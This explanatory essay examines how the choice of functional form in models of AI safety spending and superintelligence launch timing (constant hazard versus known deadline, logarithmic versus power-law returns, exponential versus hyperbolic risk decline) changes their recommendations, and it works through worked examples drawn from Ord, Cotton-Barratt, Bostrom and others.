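# How Functional Form Shapes the Answers of Models of When to Do Safety Research

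## The question of now or later, and what a model's functional form is

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People who try to reduce such risks, especially the risk from advanced AI, have limited money and working hours, and do not know when the danger will come. A foundation can pay for safety research this year, or invest the money and pay for more research later. A researcher can work on the problem directly, or first spend some years recruiting and training others. A timing model is a formal model that finds the best schedule for choices like these.

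Published models disagree about how quickly to spend money on AI safety. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a calculator for funders and concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across the board.) Dickens, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, found that the best rate never rose above 5% a year, even with a median AGI date only a decade away. Both models include a fund that earns interest and an uncertain AGI date. Their results differ partly because of their inputs and probably also because of their equations. The effect of the equations is easy to miss because a user can change every input without changing the equations.

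The answer affects when donors give their money. An online essay, *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, urges shareholders in leading AI companies to sell and donate most of the shares they mean to give away. It argues that far more safety money will arrive within a year or two, while good projects lack funding today. It concedes that holding the shares may make the donors much richer. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, has admitted that it was slow to act on its view that technical safety work was becoming more valuable.

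### Ord's considerations

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord named five effects that make an hour of work worth more or less depending on when it is done.

Only nearsightedness, the difficulty of aiming work at a distant threat, favours waiting. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer, and then learns that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. A commenter on the essay about selling shares gave a hypothetical example in which the effect is smaller. Suppose a donor values 1 dollar for a favourite project now as much as 1.70 dollars for that project in a year. Because the donor may change favourites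 in the meantime, 1.70 dollars tied to the old project is worth only 1.40 dollars of unrestricted money. Waiting is then better at any return above 40%, rather than the 70% needed if the donor's favourite were certain to stay the same.

Course setting means finding out whether the whole effort is heading the wrong way and correcting it. Self-improvement means making lasting gains in skill, organisation or influence. Growth means using labour to produce more labour, mainly by recruiting people. All three are more valuable early because their benefits have longer to accumulate. Ord guessed that an early hour of movement building could yield a hundred later hours, but he also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

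These three effects are reasons to recruit early, but they don't justify doing technical research early. For a funder who already holds money, growth is a reason to wait, because invested money earns compound interest. Nobody can put labour in a bank, as Dickens pointed out in a discussion of the model, but people can use it to build capacity, which works rather like investing. With a 20% return on capacity-building, 1% of the required labour in hand and a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan in that model was to do nothing but build capacity until 2050.

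Ord was least sure about the effect of serial depth. Deep research may need a long run of stages done in order, just as builders must finish the ninth floor of a skyscraper before starting the tenth, and this would be a reason to start even direct research earlier. His examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. *We need unhobbled donors* makes a similar argument for giving early to organisations, which ideally need years to build a track record and earn trust. Where credibility matters, that time is hard to make up for later.

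Ord generally advised doing course setting, self-improvement and growth first and most direct research later. He had in mind surveys that put human-level AI about 25 to 35 years away. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that uncertainty about the date gives extra reasons for early direct work. Later workers may never get the chance to contribute. And if AI comes soon, only the people already working on the problem can help, so each of them supplies a larger share of a smaller total. Ord has since revised his dates, and in *Broad Timelines* (2026) he gives a median of 2038 for AI with civilisation-changing effects. With less time to go, nearsightedness reduces the value of early work less.

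We can't tell from a list like this how much nearsightedness it takes to cancel a given amount of growth. Ord himself suggested that quantitative models might bring big gains.

### The simplest timing model

The simplest model needs a fund that earns interest, a rule that turns spending into research, a rule that turns research into a chance of success, and a rule for when AI arrives. Write M for the money in the fund, r for the interest rate, x for spending per year and R for the research stock, meaning accumulated safety knowledge that still protects after the spending has stopped. Then:

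dM/dt = rM − x

dR/dt = x

V = ∫ p(t) F(R(t)) dt

In the first line, the fund grows with interest and shrinks with spending. In the second, each unit of money buys one unit of research. In the third, F(R) is the chance that things go well if AI arrives when the stock is R, and p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t. The integral averages the chance of success over all possible future arrival dates. The funder picks the spending path x that makes V as large as possible without letting M fall below zero. Cook and Corlouer give nearly the same system as the simplified case of their model, except that their research rises with a power of spending and their F is an S-shaped curve.

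The density p(t) usually comes from a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which the hazard of a catastrophe is 0.01 a month. This adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because the hazard applies only until the catastrophe happens.

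In the simplest timing model, the hazard h is the rate at which AI arrives, and F separately determines whether the arrival goes badly. If h is constant, the survival probability, meaning the probability that AI has not arrived by year t, is e^(−ht), and p(t) = h e^(−ht). At h = 6% a year, the survival probability is 94% after one year, 74% after five, 55% after ten and 30% after twenty. Ord applies the same idea to writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI comes first at 1 in 5, so the project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Under the constant 6% hazard, it would keep 74%.

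Marginal value is the gain from one more unit. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the research stock adds the same amount to the chance of success. If that amount is five percentage points, going from 10 units to 11 adds about 0.7 of a percentage point, while going from 100 to 101 costs the same but adds only about 0.07, a tenth as much.

### Form and parameter

The functional form is the shape of an equation, such as a logarithm or a constant hazard. A parameter is a number the user sets in that equation. In his paper, Cotton-Barratt described his main contribution as "the functional form of these models" and collected estimates of the parameters from colleagues.

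With a constant hazard of h = 6%, the median arrival is 11.6 years away, very near Ord's median of 2038. But Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, and the constant hazard's runs from 1.8 years to 38. No other value of h matches Ord's distribution either, because changing h only stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The date by which arrival is 90% likely is always about 3.3 times as far away as the median, while for Ord it is more than 8 times as far.

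Mathematical biologists call the general problem structural sensitivity. Adamson and Morozov (2020), in *Identifying the sources of structural sensitivity in partially specified biological models*, define a model as structurally sensitive when its behaviour depends on the precise functions inside it. This can be true even of a model that is robust to changes in its parameters. They note that varying the parameters of one chosen function covers only a small part of the space of functions that would fit existing knowledge.

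The line between form and parameter is not fixed, since a modeller can often turn one into the other. In a note on how AI agents fail at long tasks, Ord had first assumed a constant hazard of failure. Gus Hamilton then fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k and gives a constant hazard when k = 1. This replaced the assumption that k = 1 with an estimate of about 0.6. But the Weibull curve is itself a choice of form. Another curve, the log-logistic, fitted the same data slightly better, and the two curves' estimates of the longest task an agent can finish 99% of the time differed by a factor of 20.

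### How form can decide the answer in advance

Form can predetermine a conclusion in three ways.

The choice of functional form can remove a quantity from a model's answer. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a standard formula for the best share of a fund to spend each year, (rη − r + δ)/η, where r is the interest rate, δ is the discount rate and η measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. If δ is 2% and η is 2, raising the interest rate from 5% to 10% raises the best share from 3.5% to 6%. If η is 0.8, the same rise cuts the share from 1.25% to zero. If η is 1, the logarithmic case, the share is 2% at any interest rate. A modeller who picks the logarithm for convenience therefore also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the interest rate has no effect on how much to spend each year.

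The direction can also be the same for every parameter value. Dickens worried about this in an earlier draft, which minimised the chance of extinction and gave no value to money left over after AGI. He feared this "trivialized the question", because a model with no other use for money will spend a lot of it. The published version values leftover money. Its spending rates were much lower, but shorter timelines still led to faster spending. That conclusion deserves more trust because it held under both forms.

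In other cases, the direction of the advice is fixed only over the range of parameter values that anyone finds plausible. For example, a fund that can buy research at a constant price until a known date does best to wait whenever its return is positive. A negative return would reverse the advice. But Cook and Corlouer put the long-run return between 3% and 15% with 90% confidence, and for anyone who accepts that range, the advice is always to wait.

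None of this makes a model wrong. A conclusion that holds for all the numbers is about as strong as a model can give, if there are good independent reasons for the form. But if the modeller chose the form because it was easy to solve, trying more numbers adds no support.

### The reference example

One small example, with numbers chosen for convenience, serves for comparison throughout.

| Piece | Form in the reference example | Number | Some other possible forms |
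|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | Continuous compound interest, no new donors | Starts at 100, r = 10% a year | New donors join over time |
| Research | Lasting stock, in proportion to spending | One unit of money buys one unit | Knowledge decays; protection stops when payment stops; crowded research yields less |
| Success | Rises with the logarithm of R | None that affects the schedule | Power law; threshold; S-curve |
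| Arrival of AI | Constant hazard | h = 6% a year | Known deadline; hazard that changes over time |

The funder starts with no research, can spend any amount at any time, and gets nothing from money left over when AI arrives. Nobody else does safety research. This is a serious simplification, as Cook and Corlouer expected the poor treatment of outside research to be the biggest weakness of their own, much larger model.

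The success row has no number because the ranking of schedules doesn't depend on one. Whether a doubling of research adds five percentage points or one, the gains from every schedule scale equally. The logarithm is also only an approximation. It rises without limit, which a probability cannot do, and it falls to minus infinity at zero research. Any plan that leaves the stock at zero for even a month therefore gets an infinitely bad score, so the best plan must start spending at once for every positive r and h. This result follows from the logarithmic form, and it would no longer be guaranteed if the model began with a small stock of research.

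It is harder to decide how much to spend immediately. A funder who saves everything for ten years can then buy 272 units of research instead of 100, but there is a 45% chance that AI arrives before the funder has bought any. Later sections calculate the best compromise and then change one part of the example at a time.

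## One deadline or a continuing hazard

The funder in the reference example does not know when AI will arrive. The problem is much simpler for a funder who does.

### A known date

Suppose AI arrives in exactly T years. One unit of money spent in year t buys one unit of research. Left in the fund until year T, the same money grows to e^(r(T − t)) and buys that many units. Research protects only when AI arrives, so early research has no advantage over last-minute research. The best plan is therefore to spend the whole fund at T. With r = 10% and T = 16.7 years, the fund of 100 grows to 529 and buys 529 units.

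This holds for any success function F that increases with research, whether it is a logarithm, a straight line or an S-curve, because the funder always wants the largest possible stock at T. Besides a positive interest rate, the conclusion requires two assumptions about form, that the price of research never changes and that the funder can buy any amount instantly. Someone who finds it absurd to buy 529 units of research in one afternoon is objecting to the second assumption, which changing the interest rate doesn't address.

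### Solving the reference example

Under a constant hazard, research bought in year t helps in every future where AI arrives after t. The expected value of one more unit is therefore

λ(t) = ∫ h e^(−hs) F′(R(s)) ds, taken from s = t to infinity,

where F′(R) is the marginal value of research when the stock is R.

One unit of money in year t costs the funder e^(−rt) of today's money, because that sum grows to one unit by then. If research in one year gave more value per unit of today's money than research in another, the funder could gain by moving money between the two years. So in every year with spending, the value must be proportional to the cost:

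λ(t) = μ e^(−rt),

where μ is a constant. Differentiating both sides gives h e^(−ht) F′(R(t)) = rμ e^(−rt), or

F′(R(t)) = (rμ/h) e^((h − r)t).

When h is below r, the right-hand side falls over time. The marginal value of research must fall with it, which happens only if the stock grows, so the funder keeps buying research. With logarithmic returns, F′ is proportional to 1/R, and the stock grows at r − h = 4% a year.

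The budget then determines R(0). The funder buys R(0) at once and afterwards spends (r − h)R(t) a year. In today's money, all the later spending costs R(0)(r − h)/h. Adding the first purchase gives R(0) × r/h, which must equal the budget of 100, so R(0) = 100 × h/r = 60.

The funder spends 60 immediately and keeps 40. Spending then starts at 2.4 a year, which is 6% of the remaining fund. The fund earns 4 and so grows by 1.6, or 4%. From then on the fund, the yearly spending and the research stock all grow at 4% until AI arrives.

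The later rate of 6% is close to the ceiling of 5% a year in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. The first purchase of 60 has no counterpart there. It is so large partly because the reference funder starts with no existing research. If other people had already done 150 units of research, the same calculation would give no immediate purchase.

A funder who ignores the calculation and spends all 100 on the first day loses little. The best plan could match that result with a fund of only 86. If each doubling of research adds five percentage points to the chance of success, the loss is about 1.1 points.

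When h is at least r, the equation gives a research stock that stays constant or shrinks. The funder cannot sell research back, so the best plan is to spend everything now. Waiting a year would add 10% to the money, but the chance that AI arrives first would be at least as large. This result holds for any success function with diminishing returns, not only the logarithm. When h is below r, the split depends on the function, as the section on returns to research explains.

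### Three arrival laws with the same mean

A constant hazard of 6% a year puts the mean arrival time at 1/0.06 = 16.7 years. If arrival were instead known to be exactly 16.7 years away, the mean would be the same, but the optimal policy in the model would be the opposite, which is to spend nothing now.

A uniform distribution lies between the two. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 33.3 years, so the mean is again 16.7 years. The density p(t) is now a constant 1/33.3, or 3% a year. With this density, the same steps as above give a stock that grows at the full 10% a year.

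Spending can't continue to the end, because research bought in the last few days would almost certainly come too late to matter. Suppose spending stops with τ years left. The last unit bought has a value of (τ/33.3)/R, which must equal μ e^(−rt). The growth condition at the same moment is (1/33.3)/R = rμ e^(−rt). Dividing the first equation by the second gives τ = 1/r = 10 years, so the funder spends for 23.3 years.

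Each of those years costs 0.1 × R(0) in today's money. Together they cost 2.33 × R(0), and the first purchase brings the total to 3.33 × R(0). Setting this equal to 100 gives R(0) = 30.

| Arrival law, mean 16.7 years | Hazard today | Spent at once | Research stock at year 10 | At year 16.7 | At year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known date | 0 | 0 | 0 | 529 | AI has arrived |
| Uniform over 33.3 years | 3% | 30 | 82 | 159 | 309 |
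| Constant hazard | 6% | 60 | 90 | 117 | 199 |

Under logarithmic returns, the formula R(t) = 100 × p(t) e^(rt)/r covers all the smooth cases. It applies while the right-hand side is rising and the hazard is below the interest rate. If the hazard rises to the interest rate and stays above it, the funder spends whatever is left and stops. The uniform law's hazard is 1/(33.3 − t), which reaches 10% when ten years remain.

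In the formula at t = 0, the share to spend today is today's hazard divided by the interest rate. The mean and median arrival dates don't appear in the formula. Funders who argue about the median may therefore be focusing on the wrong number, since immediate spending depends on the chance of arrival very soon. Ord's distribution has almost the same median as the constant hazard, but only a 10% chance of arrival in the first three years. Spread evenly, that is about 3.3% a year, which would mean spending roughly a third at once instead of 60%.

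Under the constant hazard, doubling the interest rate to 20% would also bring the first purchase down from 60 to 30. So would halving the hazard, though that would move the mean arrival to 33 years. The choice between a uniform law and a constant hazard, which a modeller might make without much thought, therefore matters here as much as a factor of two in either input.

### A single event and a danger that persists

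The h in the reference example is an arrival hazard, which describes one event at an unknown date. A catastrophe hazard is the rate at which the disaster itself occurs, and it may continue for as long as people survive.

A rate of 6% a year means very different things in the two cases. Suppose AI arrives at that rate and has a 50% chance of causing disaster when it does. Research that halves the danger gives humanity a 75% chance of avoiding disaster permanently. If instead disaster itself strikes at 6% a year forever, it still comes eventually, but research that halves the hazard raises the expected time until then from 16.7 years to 33.3.

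Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calculated the value of safety work when the hazard stays constant over time. If each century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f times the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth only one century, because the risk is the same in the next century.

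The value of reducing risk now depends on whether the danger later ends. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, Thorstad's formula values a 10% cut in this century's risk at about 20 centuries. If the risk stays at 20% in every century, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon, and if he is right, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. In a model with a single arrival date, the danger ends by assumption, because nothing more can go wrong once AI has arrived safely.

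How long a safety measure works also matters. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the same model to years and lets the effects of an action last for any period, whether the action is a law repealed after an election or a shield against asteroids. In one example, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century and 0.01% a year afterwards. Halving the risk for five years is worth about 29 years of human existence. If the higher risk never fell, the same reduction would be worth about 2.5 years.

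For a funder deciding when to spend, the two hazards differ mainly in the value of late research. Research that comes a day late is worthless under an arrival hazard, but under a persisting catastrophe hazard it still protects every year that remains. Early research is then better only because it also protects the early years, so the funder loses less by saving.

### State risk and step risk

The hazard of catastrophe can depend on how fast technology advances. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk builds up with time spent at a level of technology, as when people keep a dangerous system running. Step risk comes with each advance to a new level, as when a laboratory trains a stronger model whose properties nobody knows.

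Gan adds up the state and step hazards over a period of development. The total state hazard is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. The total step hazard is the sum over all the steps, and speed does not affect it. Suppose there are ten levels, each with a state hazard of 0.2% a month, and each step adds 1%. At one month per level, the total is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, or an 11% probability of catastrophe. At a year per level, the total is 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34, or 29%.

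Slowing down is therefore harmful in this example unless people use the time to make later systems safer. Gan expresses this as a rule for short pauses, in which a month's pause is worth mA − w. Here m is the fraction of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard during the paused month. The rule assumes that development resumes along the same path after the pause.

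Gan's scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and has a 75% risk of catastrophe over 18 months. A one-month pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about three percentage points. From month 15.9, a pause increases the risk, because the current system has become dangerous and little hazard remains ahead. The scenario includes no danger after the 18 months, an assumption that matters more in the later comparison with growth models.

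The split between the two kinds of risk is a guess, and Gan's scenario makes them equal. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) varies the share of state risk in a similar model. The risk estimates there change more than the comparisons between ways of freeing computing power for safety. This suggests that a poor guess about the split would affect the policy rankings in Gan's model less than the risk estimates.

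### When to launch

Other models take the pace of safety research as given and solve for the best time to launch the dangerous system. A funder can use them to estimate what extra time is worth when safety improves according to a formula, but not to decide how much to spend.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) is the smallest of these models. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises it as a trade-off between state risk, which accumulates in the background, and the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence. The best launch date is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

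The rule takes two lines to derive. Let b be the background hazard and q(t) the risk of disaster on launching in year t. The chance of surviving until t and then launching safely is

W(t) = e^(−bt) (1 − q(t)).

Waiting raises W as long as −q′(t)/(1 − q(t)) exceeds b. The left-hand side is the proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch, and b is the chance of dying from something else in the meantime.

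This rule holds for any smooth decline in risk, but calculating a launch date requires choosing a specific curve. Suppose launch risk is 20% today, the background hazard is 0.1% a year, and safety progress starts at 10% a year, so risk initially falls by two percentage points a year. If progress stays at 10%, the decline is exponential and the rule becomes 0.1q/(1 − q) = 0.001, which gives a launch risk of 1% and a launch near year 30.

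Now suppose each further reduction is harder than the last, so the risk follows the hyperbolic curve 0.2/(1 + t/10). With u = 1 + t/10, the rule becomes u² − 0.2u − 20 = 0. The solution is u = 4.57, which means a launch near year 36 at a risk of 4.4%. A third possibility is that no amount of research can bring the risk below 5%.

| Decline in launch risk | Risk after 3 years | Best launch | Risk at launch |
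|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 0.2e^(−0.1t) | 14.8% | Year 30 | 1.0% |
| Hyperbolic, 0.2/(1 + t/10) | 15.4% | Year 36 | 4.4% |
| Exponential down to a floor, 0.05 + 0.15e^(−0.133t) | 15.1% | Year 23 | 5.7% |

All three curves start at the same risk with the same slope. After three years they differ by only 0.6 percentage points, which is probably too little for any measurement of AI risk to detect. Yet the best launch dates are up to 13 years apart, and the risk at launch differs by a factor of almost six.

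Parameters matter here too. With the exponential curve, doubling the background hazard to 0.2% moves the launch from year 30 to year 23 and doubles the accepted risk to 2%. The launch date is about as sensitive to the background hazard as to the choice of curve, but the accepted risk is more sensitive to the curve.

Under the exponential decline, the risk at which it is best to launch does not depend on the starting risk. It is b/(b + s), where s is the yearly rate of decline. Raising the starting risk from 20% to 80% delays the best launch to year 44, but the risk at launch is still 1%. Under the hyperbolic decline, an 80% starting risk means launching near year 84, at a risk of 8.6%. So the claim that the acceptable risk does not depend on how dangerous AI is today relies on the exponential form.

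### Bostrom's launch dates

Bostrom's own model considers only the interests of people alive today, whose background hazard is ordinary death. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, which gives a mortality hazard of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year. A successful launch raises life expectancy to 1,400 years, so the hazard falls to m₁ = 1/1,400.

In a simple choice between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy if its risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If a successful launch would add only 20 years of life, the limit is 33%.

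When people can wait for safety research, the expected years of life from a launch in year t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) (1 − q(t))/m₁.

The first term counts the years lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the many years of life that follow. Bostrom assumes that q declines exponentially, which makes the best launch risk (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s). This is nearly Binder's formula with mortality as the background hazard. At 10% progress a year, the best launch risk is about 19%. Binder's formula gave 1%, mostly because its background hazard was 25 times smaller. The size of that hazard depends on whose survival the modeler chooses to count.

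*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has tables of the best delay for many starting risks and rates of progress. With a 50% starting risk, the best delay is zero at 1% progress a year, 9.4 years at 10%, 3.9 years at 50% and about one year at 99%. Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. If research achieves little, waiting only lets more people die, and if it achieves a lot, people do not need to wait long. (One published entry looks like a slip. For a 95% starting risk and 1% progress it has 14.3 years, the same as for 80%, while the formula gives about 31.)

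We can test how much of this depends on the exponential by putting a hyperbolic decline with the same initial rate into the formula for E(t). The table below assumes a starting risk of 50%.

| Safety progress per year at the start | Delay, exponential | Risk at launch | Delay, hyperbolic | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 7.1 years | 29% |
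| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 4.4 years | 12% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 2.7 years | 7% |
| 99% | 1.0 years | 0.5% | 2.0 years | 5% |

With the hyperbolic curve, the delay is still longest at middling rates of progress, so the finding about very fast and very slow progress does not depend on the exponential. The accepted risks do depend on it, and at 99% progress the two curves give risks that differ by a factor of ten. At 10% progress, the hyperbolic curve brings the launch forward by two years, whereas in the Binder example it pushed the launch back by six. This is because people launch early when the background hazard is high, and by then slowing progress has already made waiting less useful. With a low hazard, they wait long enough to reach the hyperbolic curve's slow tail, where there is still risk left to remove.

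Bostrom's tables also have regions where the results depend almost entirely on the parameters. With a 50% starting risk, 1% progress a year and no discounting, the best plan is to launch at once. Discounting future years of life at 3% a year changes this to a wait of 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. With progress at 50% a year, all three versions give a delay of between 3.2 and 3.9 years.

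Bostrom doubted that progress would be constant, and in a later model he divided it into phases with different rates. Once an AGI exists but before anyone deploys it, researchers can study the real system. In one scenario they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% for one year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. Combining eight such scenarios with seven starting risks gives 56 cases, and a pause is best in 44 of them.

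In 32 of those 44 cases, the best pause is 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is exactly when one assumed phase ends and the next begins. The general advice to pause while research is fast and end the pause when it slows seems sound, but the recommended lengths mostly come directly from the assumed phase timings. If the fast phases lasted twice as long, many of the recommended pauses would lengthen to match.

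The timing of safety work depends more on a related assumption, that the rapid progress after AGI proceeds at the same percentage rate however long researchers have prepared. In the scenarios with years of research before AGI, Bostrom also let people shorten that stage. In one with 20 years of early research at 5% progress and a 50% starting risk, the best plan skips all 20 years, builds AGI immediately and pauses for 1.3 years. If early research is what makes the later research productive, the case for skipping it is weaker.

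Adding safety tests changes the best plan from a launch date to a rule for responding to results. Tests raise the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years in one scenario and cut it from 6.3 to 4.2 in another, so the ability to learn is not in itself a reason to launch later or earlier.

### Hazards that policy can change

Environmental economists have studied catastrophes at uncertain dates since the 1970s. Clarke and Reed (1994) modeled a pollution-related collapse with a hazard rate. Tsur and Zemel (1996) instead assumed that disaster strikes when pollution crosses an unknown threshold. The difference resembles the one between state and step risk. A hazard that depends on the level of pollution continues even if that level stays constant, while an unknown threshold poses a risk only when pollution rises above its previous peak.

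*Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) compares four cases in one model of a fishery, whose manager wants to maximise income from the catch over time. The threat is either a total collapse of the stock or a lasting fall in its growth rate, and the hazard is either fixed regardless of the stock or smaller when the stock is larger. Without any threat, the best stock is the one at which an extra fish adds r to natural growth, the same return as money in a bank.

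| Threat | Hazard fixed from outside | Hazard that falls as the stock grows |
|---|---|---|
| Total collapse of the stock | Fish more | Could go either way |
| Lasting fall in growth | No change before the event | Fish less |

The top left result has the same structure as the reference example. A collapse would destroy the stock, so the manager adds the hazard to the interest rate and takes more fish now. With a standard logistic growth curve (growth of s(1 − s) at stock s, with 1 as the natural maximum), adding a hazard of 6% to an interest rate of 10% lowers the best stock from 45% of its natural maximum to 42%. The reference funder likewise loses whatever remains in the fund when AI arrives, so it spends the money sooner. Hurrying is reckless in the fishery because it runs down the resource, but cautious for the funder because the money buys protection.

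When the manager can influence the hazard, a second effect works against the first, because leaving fish in the water makes collapse less likely. Whether the manager keeps more or fewer fish than without any threat then depends on a parameter, the slope of the hazard, rather than on the functional form. In the logistic example, the manager keeps more if raising the stock by ten percentage points cuts the annual hazard by more than about 0.4 of a percentage point.

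The bottom row depends on a simplification. Polasky and his co-authors assumed that income rises in proportion to the catch, which is partly why an outside threat to growth doesn't affect the manager's plan. de Zeeuw and Zemel (2012), in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, used a curved benefit from emissions and damage that grows with the square of pollution. In their model, the threat of a jump in damage lowers emissions from the start. If the hazard rises steeply with pollution, the optimal level of emissions can even be lower before the jump than after it. When they replaced the jump with a "doomsday" that wipes out all value, emissions were again higher under a constant hazard, and the effect was ambiguous under a rising one.

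A modeller therefore has to decide what remains after the event as well as when it happens. A funder who can still do good with money after AI arrives loses less by saving it, which fits the low spending rates in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. The reference example also assumes that the funder's choices don't affect the hazard. A funder who could pay to delay AI, as well as to make it safer, would face the same kind of trade-off as the manager whose fish stock affects the chance of collapse.

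## Logarithmic, power-law and threshold returns to research

The reference funder spends 60 at once because each doubling of research adds the same amount to the chance of success. Many timing models simply assume a logarithmic relationship like this. Dickens did so in an earlier essay, *giving now vs later for existential risk an initial approach*, where cutting the risk by a fixed proportion takes exponentially increasing spending. That description could fit two different curves. Suppose the risk is 40% and the first doubling of spending reduces it to 20%. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling removes the same number of percentage points, so the next one removes all the remaining risk. If every doubling instead removes the same share of the remaining risk, the curve is not logarithmic and the next doubling removes only ten points.

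### Problems of unknown difficulty

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt argued for logarithmic returns from uncertainty about how much work a problem needs. He considered a problem that takes D units of work to solve, where any smaller amount achieves nothing and nobody knows D. For some problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D. As a rough test for such cases, he proposed that no range from X to 10X should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

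A simple distribution that can pass this test spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from a lowest plausible difficulty x to a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance that R units of work are enough is then

log(R/x) / log(y/x).

If x is 1 and y is 10,000, each tenfold increase in work adds 25 percentage points, and each doubling adds about 7.5. The five points per doubling in earlier examples would fit a difficulty spread over 20 doublings, a factor of about a million. The derivative of the formula is 1/(R ln(y/x)), so the marginal value is proportional to 1/R.

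The smooth curve describes people's beliefs about a problem that itself has a sharp threshold. Researchers who would recognise a solution learn something each time they fail to find one. After 100 units of work without success, they can rule out every difficulty up to 100, and the chance that the next unit solves the problem doubles from 0.11% to 0.22%. People working on AI safety may not find out whether they have done enough until AI arrives. In that case they can't update in this way, and a timing model should use the original curve.

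Cotton-Barratt stressed that the even spread is only an approximation. Nobody can spread probability evenly over all orders of magnitude, because there are infinitely many of them. Outside the range from x to y, the formula gives probabilities below zero or above one. In his illustration, the approximation was rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

It can also fail when people know something about the size of the task. If a project includes 1,000 units of routine work on top of an unknown part, the first 1,000 units can't finish it. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps when the work reaches that level. By contrast, a 50% chance that a problem has no solution halves the value of every schedule, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

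### From one problem to a field

Cotton-Barratt extended the argument to fields that, like AI safety, consist of many problems. He assumed that the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more valuable on average, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the others. Each tenfold range of difficulty contains about as many problems as the one before, so solving them brings about the same total benefit but takes ten times as much work. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, the total benefit therefore rises with the logarithm of work. The result is similar if they start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of work.

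Returns diminish more slowly if researchers know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. In one example, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work, the marginal return falls by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 for logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9.

It is easier to compare such cases using a power law, in which the marginal value of research is proportional to R^(−θ). The returns exponent θ measures how fast returns diminish:

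- At θ = 0, every unit of research is worth the same.
- At θ = 0.5, success rises with the square root of research.
- At θ = 1, returns are logarithmic, and doubling the stock halves the marginal value.
- At θ = 2, doubling the stock cuts the marginal value to a quarter.

Over that doubling of work, θ is about 0.5 for the field of 100 problems and about 0.9 for the field of 200. Cotton-Barratt doubted that real fields behave like the smaller one. Its returns hold up because researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer remaining problems, while real research usually raises new questions.

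In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared the theory with observed progress in several areas. The theory is weakest at the beginning and end of a field, and Cotton-Barratt mentioned evidence of square-root returns in young fields. This would mean θ = 0.5 for a field like AI safety in its early years, though the evidence is based on counts of leading contributors rather than discoveries.

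### Work for early AI or for late AI

In his 2015 report on allocating risk mitigation, Cotton-Barratt used the logarithm to compare two kinds of safety work. One would help if human-level AI came within 20 years, and the other if it came in 20 to 70 years. He gathered estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Eight people estimated the relative probabilities after a discussion. He collected five estimates of each of the other ratios, without a discussion.

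| Factor | Ratio | Lowest and highest estimate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, the probability of AI arriving in the period | Early to late | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n, the relevance of work done now | Early to late | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| r, the total work done before AI arrives | Late to early | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| h, the work done so far | Late to early | 1 to 10 | 3 |

His r and h are amounts of work, not the interest rate and hazard of the reference example.

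The first model assumes that work done now does not affect how much work others do later. Under logarithmic returns, a unit of work is worth ten times as much when the total is a tenth as large. Multiplying the median ratios gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work for early AI is about three times as valuable as work for late AI, even though his colleagues thought early AI less than a quarter as likely.

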